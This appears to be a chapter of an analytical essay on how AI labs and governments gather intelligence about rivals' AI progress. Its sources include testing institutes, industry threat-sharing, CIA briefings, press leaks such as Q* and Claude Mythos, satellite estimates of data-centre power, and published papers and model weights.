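Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes have run joint exercises in which several test the same model and compare their methods. This helps a government judge another institute's results, because a model's score can depend on how testers set it up.

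The institutes get most of their non-public information from developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar access, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies before release. In return, developers get expert testing and some goodwill from a government that might otherwise regulate them more heavily.

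An institute with such an agreement can test a model itself instead of relying on the company's description. It can therefore get accurate results for the abilities it tests, and get them before the model's public release. But the company normally chooses which model to hand over and when, so a government may learn about the next product without learning about a stronger model that the company uses only internally.

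These agreements don't help labs learn about one another, except through what the institutes publish, because a government that passed one developer's secrets to another would soon lose its access. They also don't help a government learn about foreign labs that haven't signed. British tests of OpenAI's models, for example, don't show what DeepSeek has built but not released.

### What rival companies may tell each other

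OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing signs of distillation since April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), citing Bloomberg, called the collaboration unusual. Chinese state media described it as evidence of American anxiety about China's progress.

Pooling such signs helps because a distiller can spread its requests across several companies. Suppose a reseller opens 40 accounts at each of three labs, and each lab investigates only when it sees 100 linked accounts. No lab would investigate on its own, but if they compared payment details, they would find a network of 120. They would also learn more about which skills a Chinese developer wants. They would learn much less about one another, because a list of suspicious accounts doesn't show what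 a lab's next model can do.

Competition law is one reason the exchange is so narrow. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may talk to each other, but a court can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of an illegal agreement, or as a violation in itself if it harms competition. Courts consider how few companies dominate the market, how recent and specific the information is, and whether it is public. All three factors would weigh against a handful of labs telling each other their release dates, prices or plans to buy chips. European law can be stricter. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a single meeting between competitors could be enough for a violation.

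Sharing information about attacks carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because the information is mostly technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. Signs of distillation are also mostly technical. Even so, each company is safer deciding for itself whether to ban an account, because a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott.

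Older American guidance for health-care providers set strict conditions for exchanging commercial data between competitors. An outside party had to collect the figures, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute, none could account for more than a quarter of any statistic, and no individual provider's data could be identifiable. The agencies withdrew even this guidance in 2023 as too permissive. Data that met those conditions would be almost useless for watching a rival lab. If a lab's progress varied unpredictably by 0.7 months each month, an illustrative figure, a report that was perfect when the data was collected would typically be off by about 1.2 months three months later. Averaging the labs' data would also hide which lab was ahead.

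### The CIA's briefings to American companies

On 8 December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies secret intelligence about China's AI work. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the newspaper calling this "a significant shift in practice" meant to help American firms keep their lead over China. The *Post* added that the briefings appeared to break a long-standing policy against giving companies foreign trade secrets for competitive advantage.

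The CIA has set up a new unit to handle the briefings, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), which summarises the *Post*'s report. The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the *Post* could not independently establish which firms were taking part or how much intelligence they were getting. The American officials told the newspaper that the programme reflected growing concern that China was using spies to obtain American technology and pass it to Chinese companies. The CIA declined to comment, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond.

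The public account therefore comes from unnamed officials, and it leaves out what a competitor would most want to know. Briefing American labs on a Chinese lab's techniques would be closer to handing over a trade secret than briefing them on its unreleased models' capabilities. American labs are ahead overall, so they may gain more from learning about Chinese progress and plans than from copying Chinese methods.

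### The policy against commercial spying

American agencies have long refused to spy for companies. Advisers to President Nixon rejected a plan to give intelligence to American carmakers struggling against Japanese competition, and Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, met strong resistance when he raised a similar idea. In the early 1990s a CIA officer told the agency's director that he would give his life for his country but not for a company.

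President Obama put the policy in writing in 2014, in a directive that banned spying to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence, which is mostly intercepted communications, repeated the ban. As Baker explains, the ban had large gaps. Agencies could steal a foreign company's secrets to inform government policymakers, or to catch the company paying bribes or evading sanctions. They could even share intelligence with American companies, as long as the purpose was not to give them a competitive advantage.

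The purpose of the CIA's briefings therefore matters more than the fact that companies receive them. A warning about how Chinese hackers break into labs would fit the old policy. But officials told the *Post* that the briefings were meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, which looks like what Obama's directive was meant to stop. The CIA could argue that the aim is national security and that any help to the companies is incidental. That argument gets easier to make as AI becomes more important to the military, which makes the ban harder to apply.

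David Cohen, a deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, made the strongest public argument for ending the ban in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), two months before the *Post*'s report. He wrote that the policy had made sense when governments controlled most of the technology that mattered for security and the United States had more secrets to lose than to gain. But private companies now make many of the important advances, he argued, and China has challenged or erased the American lead in several fields. Other countries never stopped spying, and Cohen cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

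Cohen wanted the government to formally lift the ban and set rules to protect competition and keep politicians from using the intelligence for personal or partisan ends. He would allow commercial spying only against adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would share the results only within specified fields of advanced technology, according to 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *South China Morning Post*. At the end of October, the Trump administration had not revoked the ban. If the *Post* is right, the CIA began briefing companies without the public policy change Cohen had called for.

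### Who gets the intelligence, and whether it helps

Intelligence lawyers have objected to such sharing for decades because they could not say which companies should benefit, a question Baker heard at the NSA in the early 1990s. A chosen company might have influential foreign shareholders, or security so weak that the intelligence would leak and expose the source. A company left out could complain to Congress, and Baker expects that some complaints of favouritism would be justified. Briefing five big AI companies and none of their smaller competitors would raise this problem.

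Peter Chase, a former American diplomat now at the German Marshall Fund, made a related objection to Cohen's proposal, 观察者网 reports. He warned that officials with something valuable to hand out could become corrupt. He also argued that companies reveal secrets to governments, for example in patent applications, because they trust governments to protect those secrets. He said they might stop doing so in a country known for stealing technology. Baker thinks corruption may already have hurt China's programme. He suspects, though he admits he may be wrong, that Chinese military hackers began selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder. That would help explain why Beijing moved much of the work to its civilian intelligence service.

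Even without corruption, the intelligence may be of little use. Baker recounts a story from the first war against Iraq, in which agencies gave a general excellent reports on Iraq's leaders and armed forces. The general was about to send heavy tanks across the desert, and he said that all he needed to know was how deep the sand was. AI labs might have the same problem, because a spy may not know which details about a training run matter. A secret may also become public by the time the agency has collected it, checked it and written it up.

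Baker proposes that companies repeatedly tell the agencies what they need. This would take time from senior researchers, who would also need security clearances. The companies would have to strengthen their security and accept limits on foreign investors. The CIA would also learn from the companies' questions what they were working on and what they didn't know. Baker thinks the experiment is worth trying under these conditions, though he expects defence contractors to be the first customers.

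The *Post*'s report does not show whether the briefings have helped anyone. If they contain little more than analysis of public Chinese papers and models, the labs' own researchers could probably do that analysis better. The briefings would be more valuable if they drew on CIA sources inside Chinese labs, because American companies have few legal ways to learn about those labs' unreleased models.

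### China's response

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning expressed serious concern and said American intelligence agencies were blurring the line between security and competition, according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). She said stealing commercial secrets undermined fair competition and promised that China would protect its companies.

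The dispute had begun in September, when the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the United States was expanding its spying on Chinese companies, especially in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of openly declaring Chinese companies legitimate targets. In October the ministry published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreign organizations, and China's science ministry proposed export limits on 14 technologies in fields including AI. 观察者网 does not say that Ellis's announcement caused either measure. Stricter secrecy in China would make the CIA's collection harder, and it could also reduce what outsiders learn legally if Chinese labs publish less or discourage their staff from talking to foreigners.

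### Sharing in return for restraint

These arrangements let partners share information, often about a common rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when the leader in a technology race would share discoveries with the rival itself. In their model, two states do research whose results arrive unpredictably. Each advance brings some immediate benefit, but some also harm both states. The first state to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

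The leader in AI can offer a pact in which it shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The laggard gets useful knowledge without repeating the leader's work or mistakes, and the leader faces less pressure to rush. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

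Sharing discoveries can persuade a laggard not to race when offering money would fail. If the leader made regular payments, it would eventually get so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and continue racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

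Stafford and Trager find that when being first to the milestone is worth a great deal, a pact between the leader and the laggard can sometimes avoid a race, but only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind can't put enough pressure on the leader to make it share, while one that is almost level has a good chance of winning and so presumably has little reason to give up. If the smaller advances along the way are worth little, however, a distant laggard may be willing to stay out of the race.

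Britain's experience in 1942 and 1943 resembles the case where the gap is too large. Once the Americans were well ahead on the atomic bomb, they saw little to gain from sharing and cut Britain off. The comparison is loose, because Britain was an ally and the Quebec Agreement did not require it to give up its own bomb.

Both sides would have to estimate the gap between them before they could tell whether a pact was possible. Suppose a pact works only if the laggard is between 3 and 9 months behind, and the best estimate is 6 months. If the estimate's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 months, the true gap has about an 81% chance of falling in that range. If the standard deviation is 4.6 months, the chance drops to about 49%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Stafford and Trager.

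Stafford and Trager show that a pact can survive even when neither side can fully check whether the other is complying. They also point out that a leader hiding a discovery would often have to keep it out of its products, and so give up the profit from it. This deters cheating less in AI, where a lab can benefit from a hidden model by using it for its own research.

The leader could hand over all its research up to a fixed date, or share specified discoveries on a schedule. With a six-month delay, the laggard would get an accurate but old account of the leader's techniques. The leader would also have to withhold its most dangerous discoveries. Critics of the nuclear treaty argue that help with civilian nuclear programs has sometimes spread weapons technology. Civilian and military uses may be even harder to separate in AI, since a better training method can improve both harmless and dangerous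 models.

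## Press, newsletters and analysts who watch from outside

A lab or government can read the press without anyone's permission and at almost no legal risk. It pays for some subscriptions and for staff who can judge technical claims. But it gains less than it would from a secret source, because its competitors read the same stories. Reporters mostly learn about a rival's products, people and plans, while analysts learn about its resources by studying satellite images, permits and chip sales.

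### From an insider to a rival's decision

A story about an unreleased model often begins when an employee who has seen part of the work tells a reporter. A careful reporter looks for a second source and asks the company for comment. An editor then shortens the story and writes a headline, and other outlets rewrite it without speaking to the sources. Somebody at a rival lab reads one version and passes it to a manager, who may move researchers onto the problem or bring a release forward.

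Errors can enter at every step. If each of four steps kept a claim accurate 90% of the time, independently of the others, the claim would reach the manager intact about 66% of the time. It is also hard to allow for a source's motive, because reporters protect their sources' names. An employee might exaggerate a project's dangers to get it stopped, or its value because they own shares in the company.

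Reporters also differ in how well they understand what they see. *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, published by Sources, describes a journalist's walk through the company's new research unit. He could confirm that the unit was small and sat beside Mark Zuckerberg's desk, and that several well-known recruits worked there. He couldn't decipher the whiteboards, which may have shown plans for the next model.

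An accurate report can still mislead readers who don't know what is normal at the company. In December 2025 the press obtained a memo in which Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, two weeks after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the leadership had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and focus on one goal. The memo was therefore good evidence of OpenAI's priorities that month but weaker evidence that the company was in trouble. A rival that didn't know about the earlier code reds could reasonably have taken it for a sign of unusual alarm.

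### Q* and OpenAI's first reasoning model

Reuters published the best-known early report of OpenAI's work on reasoning, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, on 22 November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman as chief executive the previous Friday, and the company had agreed to take him back the day before the report appeared. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board, warning of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. The report also described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematics problems at the level of a young school pupil. Some staff thought it might be a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

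Reuters' sources described the letter as one item in a long list of the board's grievances, a detail that ForkLog's *Media* kept in its summary. Reuters went further in its first headline, which said the letter had "precipitated" the dismissal. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote only that the discovery may have contributed. But within about a day, Android Authority's *OpenAI reportedly made a potentially scary AI breakthrough* (2023) reported that the warning had triggered Altman's exit.

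Outsiders also tried to work out the technique from the name Q\*. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough* records the popular guess that it combined Q-learning, a method for learning how valuable each possible action is, with A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path to a goal.

Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. On 12 September OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and found that the model performed better when it spent longer reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1 scored an average of 74% on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

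| Claim in November 2023 | What later became known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Correct; Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak" |
| It could do school mathematics | Plausible, and o1 could do much harder mathematics |
| Some staff thought it was a breakthrough | Borne out by o1's results, though not by any threat to humanity |
| The letter led to Altman's dismissal | Doubtful; a law firm's review for OpenAI found that safety and the pace of development were not the reason |
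| Q* combined Q-learning and A* | Unsupported by anything OpenAI has published about o1 |

The reports were therefore right that the project existed and roughly right about its subject, almost ten months before the release. They were least reliable about the part that made the story newsworthy, the board's reasons for acting.

A rival could have used these reports to justify a small team to test whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made its own models reason better, but it could not have used them to copy o1 or predict its release date. Suppose the rival had thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI had a working method of this kind, and judged the Reuters report four times as likely if this was true as if it was false. Its estimate would rise to about 31%. If a small exploratory project is worth running whenever that probability exceeds 20%, the report would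 have justified one even though the rival still thought OpenAI probably had no such method, but it would not have justified rebuilding the whole research programme. Google DeepMind was already interested in combining language models with the search methods behind its Go-playing program AlphaGo, so for DeepMind the news was mainly that people at OpenAI thought something similar was working.

### How Claude Mythos became public

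Mythos leaked by accident. Anthropic published its website through an outside content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files had been open to anyone who knew how to request them. One was a draft blog post announcing a new model. Quartz credits Nolan, a reporter at *Fortune*, with identifying the exposed data. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, also examined the documents.

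*Fortune* told Anthropic about the store on Thursday 26 March 2026, and Anthropic closed it. Nolan (2026) described the draft that evening in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model and considered it by far the most powerful it had developed. The model scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but it was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic planned to give it first to organizations that could use it to strengthen their software against attack. A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a model and called it a "step change".

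This was much better evidence than the Q* report. *Fortune* had the company's own document, outside experts had checked it, and the company confirmed the main point the same day. The rollout also matched the draft. In April, Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a little over 40 organizations, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The draft was marketing copy, but later measurements of the jump in capability supported its general claim.

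Rivals learned that the model had finished training and belonged to a new, more expensive tier above Opus. They also learned which skills had improved most and who would get it first, but not how Anthropic had made it or how many weeks earlier training had finished.

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, the software through which Claude reads and edits a programmer's files, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. A competitor could use the code to study how Anthropic had built the product, but not how it had trained the underlying model. Such mistakes may become more useful to rivals, since AI coding tools can now search public file stores automatically and pick out the interesting documents.

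### Who writes the story, and what they stand to gain

Large news organizations can put several reporters on a story and have editors and lawyers check it before publication. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios story of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources. Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. With so many sources, it is unlikely that one person with a grudge invented the story. But the number of sources doesn't show that the models are dangerous, because employees of the same company hear the same internal arguments and may share a mistaken view.

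Trade publications follow fewer companies more closely. After OpenAI's first developer conference, in November 2023, The Information reminded readers that it had reported two of the main announcements, custom chatbots and an app store for them, months earlier. A few months is long enough for a competitor to prepare its own version. But an outlet advertising itself has no reason to list predicted launches that never happened, so two successes are little evidence of how often its stories prove right.

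Specialist newsletters often interpret other people's reporting. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further, and argued that the government was in effect starting to regulate releases. A rival planning its own launch would find that argument useful, but the evidence for it comes from the *Journal*.

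Some people who work at AI companies write newsletters about AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises new research in *Import AI*. In one issue he described Aurora, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Its developers tested it on models with 1.1 billion parameters and got a lower final error than with two existing methods, Muon and NorMuon. Clark pointed out that they had tested it only at small scale. He also reported that Alexander Doria, a researcher at the company Pleias, had independently found that it beat Muon on a smaller model.

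Competitors can trust such a summary fairly well because they can read the original research and repeat the test. Clark's position at Anthropic matters more when he writes about AI policy or the pace of progress, where the company has its own interests. It also matters more in what he leaves out, because he presumably knows about internal work that he can't discuss. His silence on a subject therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic isn't working on it.

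SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, sells its data-centre model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The firm has reason to be careful, since paying customers will eventually notice if its forecasts are wrong, but it also has an incentive to publish striking theories because attention brings in customers.

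### Rumours, hype and planted stories

Most rumours about coming models now circulate on the social network X. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) traces a typical route. An account called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts a claim. Another called "Chubby", with more than 130,000, repeats it, and investors and executives add their own speculation. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. News accounts soon repeated this theory with siren emojis.

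The unreleased models in METR's later assessment fit Patel's general idea that Anthropic had something stronger it hadn't released. They don't confirm the names or that one model was training the next. Most observers would have expected Anthropic to have unreleased models anyway, so the part of the theory that turned out right was the least informative.

Other accounts look for evidence in AI companies' products. Tibor Blaho reverse-engineers their software to find unannounced features, and TestingCatalog posts similar leaks. References to a new model in a company's app are strong evidence that someone there is preparing for it, though the company may still cancel the launch.

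Companies encourage some of the excitement. In an interview for Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described an unreleased model code-named Spud as both "qualitatively" and "quantitatively" better and able to solve much harder problems. An executive can say this about almost any new model. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from most customers was more convincing because it meant turning away sales. But the White House was reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, in which case the company may have given up fewer sales by restricting access.

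AI companies also shape coverage by giving reporters access to executives. After GPT-5's troubled launch in 2025, OpenAI invited reporters to dinner with Altman, which Platformer called damage control. Altman admitted there that the company had "screwed some things up" in the rollout. Readers can give that admission more weight than a boast, since inventing it would not have served OpenAI's interests. Occupy SF's *I went inside OpenAI's secretive San Francisco headquarters* describes off-the-record seminars that OpenAI has held there for journalists. Such events can improve a reporter's technical understanding, but the company decides what to teach.

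A company can also plant a story and hide its part in it. In 2011 Facebook secretly hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to persuade newspapers and bloggers to criticise Google's handling of users' privacy. The plan failed when a blogger who had received the pitch published the emails. AI labs have stronger motives to plant stories about themselves. A lab might exaggerate an internal model's abilities to attract investors or discourage a competitor, or play them down to avoid regulation. Planted stories that succeed stay hidden, so nobody knows how common they are.

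### Measuring data centres from above

Analysts can check some claims against satellite images. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data centre his company xAI was building around Memphis, had reached one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Epoch AI then published an image in which it could find cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site can't run many more of them than it can cool.

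Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group makes such estimates. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. A large AI data centre usually has rows of backup generators, an electrical substation nearby, and cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building. Analysts count the units and fans and measure their size. They then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

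IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

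The method doesn't always work so well. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its power estimate came to 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also can't estimate the power of standard Amazon data centres, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI therefore compares as many sources as it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

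Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, which gives a likely range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead of Colossus 2, at about 1,037 megawatts. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the chance that New Carlisle is larger is only about 60%.

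Other analysts reach different rankings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis put it fourth.

Permits list the buildings, generators and turbines a company plans to build, sometimes years ahead, as well as those it has built. A company that has started spending billions of dollars on a site is probably serious about it. But permits go out of date, and companies sometimes build before they get them. At xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, campaigners who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33 gas turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and the data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may be new turbines rather than miscounting.

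Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites are in the United States. The method should therefore help Chinese observers of American labs more than American observers of Chinese ones. It is also cheap, because images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent enough to show when builders clear land or put on a roof. Analysts buy sharper commercial images when they need to count cooling fans.

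### What computing power can't show

Analysts can use an estimate of power to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI uses records of chip sales and ownership to infer which chips a company has probably installed, assuming that they go into use about three months after sale. For Nvidia's recent systems, it multiplies each chip's power by about 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment. On that basis, 946 megawatts would run about 450,000 chips rated at 1,200 watts each.

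The number of chips limits how large a training run can be:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

If each chip can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 30% of that in practice, 450,000 chips working for 90 days can do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A rumour that xAI had used a hundred times that many to train a model at Colossus 2 in three months would have to be false, even allowing for error in the estimate.

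Below that limit, one lab may need a third of the computing power that another needs for an equally capable model, because it has better data or training methods. Labs also divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and outsiders can't see the division. They may not even know which company is using the chips. In May 2026 xAI agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity from its Colossus sites. An analyst who had credited all of that capacity to xAI would have overestimated xAI's computing power and underestimated Anthropic's. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed the agreement in a stock-market filing, but many such contracts stay secret.

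Physical and commercial traces reveal more when a technique needs something unusual. In the 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, inferred from the rising share price of a lithium producer that American hydrogen bombs used lithium. AI labs mostly buy the same kinds of chips for every method they try, so outsiders can learn the scale of their work from their orders but little about its content.

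### Contracts, job advertisements and busy offices

Public purchasing records are useful mainly for watching governments, since private labs publish no comparable notices. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers used 343 contracts to study what AI equipment the Chinese military was buying. Such records can show which uses of AI an army is paying for and who its suppliers are, but the army can keep its most sensitive purchases out of them.

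Outside observers can also learn about AI labs' plans from their job advertisements. In January 2025 OpenAI advertised for engineers to join a new robotics team, which showed that it was returning to a field it had left a few years earlier. A job advertisement is a fairly reliable sign that a company wants to do something, and it may appear a year or more before any product. It doesn't show whether the company will hire good people or make progress.

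Bets may also reflect inside information. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that people had wagered nearly $10 million in a week on the latest OpenAI model, and that companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential knowledge. If employees bet anyway, a sudden change in the odds could warn rivals of a release. But a rumour on X can also move the odds, so a rival that treats the rumour and the odds as separate evidence may be counting one claim twice.

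Some people watch activity at labs' offices for signs that a launch is near. The practice has no established record of success, and launches are now so common that it would be easy to mistake coincidence for skill. If a lab released something notable every three weeks on average, at random times, there would be a 28% chance of a release in the week after any given busy night. With five such labs, at least one would release something in about 81% of weeks. To show that the method works, watchers would have to record all their predictions beforehand, count the failures, and beat those figures.

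A better-known version of the idea is that heavy business at pizzerias near the Pentagon means staff are working late on a military operation. A blogger tested it with 648 posts from an account that tracks how busy the pizzerias are, using a local bar to account for evenings when every venue was busy. He found no unusual rise before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 or the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Two events are too few to be conclusive, and the account posts irregularly. But the signal should be easier to detect at the Pentagon than at an AI lab, because the Pentagon's largest operations are rarer than product launches and involve many more people.

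## Published research and released models

Labs also reveal a good deal to their rivals openly. They publish papers to attract researchers and documents to accompany new models, and they release the models themselves to win customers. Anyone can legally read or test most of this on the day it appears. But each lab chooses what to release, so rivals should base their trust in the material on how much of it they can check.

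### What an outsider can check

A research paper usually describes one method and compares it with others. A rival can follow the reasoning, and can repeat the experiment if the authors share their code and the experiment is cheap enough. Authors tend to leave out failed experiments, though knowing about these could save a competitor months. DeepSeek's researchers did describe two failures in their January 2025 paper on R1. They had tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning separately and searching through many possible continuations, as Go programs do, but neither worked well enough to keep.

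In a technical report on a model, developers typically give the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and sometimes its size and design. They rarely give the data mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text went into training, and outsiders have no good way to work it out.

A system card describes the safety tests a lab ran before releasing a model. It can reveal more than a technical report, because the lab has to discuss abilities it might not advertise, such as hacking, and outside testers often contribute results. Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. But an accurate card can still leave out the lab's internal models.

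With a paid account, a competitor can test a model on its own problems instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests. It may also learn something about the model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through ordinary queries for less than $20. OpenAI then changed its interface to make the method harder to use. However, the provider can see the competitor's test questions and can change the model at any time. Safeguards also distort tests of dangerous skills, since a model that refuses to write an attack scores the same as one that can't.

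Testing an open-weight model avoids most of these problems. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or swap the model. The testers also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

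Even with a model's weights, a rival can learn little about where its abilities came from. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* describes the design of Moonshot AI's largest model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, but lists the amount of training text and how Moonshot collected and labelled it as "undisclosed". Developers sometimes reveal some of this information themselves. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, had the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and owed all its gains to more reinforcement learning and to artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Competitors learned from this that two months of later-stage training could produce a large improvement without a new base model, but they did not get the practice environments.

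### Reading silence

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them. They announced it in the American journal *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to argue that the Soviet Union should build one too.

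Flyorov correctly inferred from the absence of fission papers that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, before the US Army had set up the Manhattan Project. American physicists had been withholding such papers since 1940, at first voluntarily. His letter was probably not what persuaded the Soviet leadership, because spies had begun sending it British documents about the bomb the previous autumn. But he had needed only the journals in a provincial library, at almost no cost.

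The silence was informative because physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery. If the leading American groups had averaged five papers every six months, and papers appeared independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in six months without a secret project would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If a secret project would produce complete silence 80% of the time, silence would be about 120 times as likely with a project as without one. That would be enough to raise a 20% suspicion of a project to 97%.

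That figure is too high, since physicists might have dropped fission for other war work, and many did move to radar. If Flyorov had thought there was a one in five chance of silence without a bomb project, the ratio would have been 4, and his 20% suspicion would have risen to 50%. To be more confident, he had to rule out the innocent explanations. The missing authors included the people best able to build a bomb, which helped him do that.

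Silence from an AI lab today is much weaker evidence of a secret project. A lab that publishes on a topic once a year on average has a 61% chance of publishing nothing on it in a given half-year. Even if a secret project made silence certain, silence would be only 1.6 times as likely with the project as without it, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 29%. Labs also have many ordinary reasons to say nothing, including patents, lawsuits over training data and a wish to keep customers guessing.

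Missing test results are just as ambiguous. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 in June, and a rival might have guessed that the model had scored poorly. CAISI then found that the model was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. In August Z.ai made hacking one of the main selling points of GLM-5.3.

### Publication by American and Chinese labs

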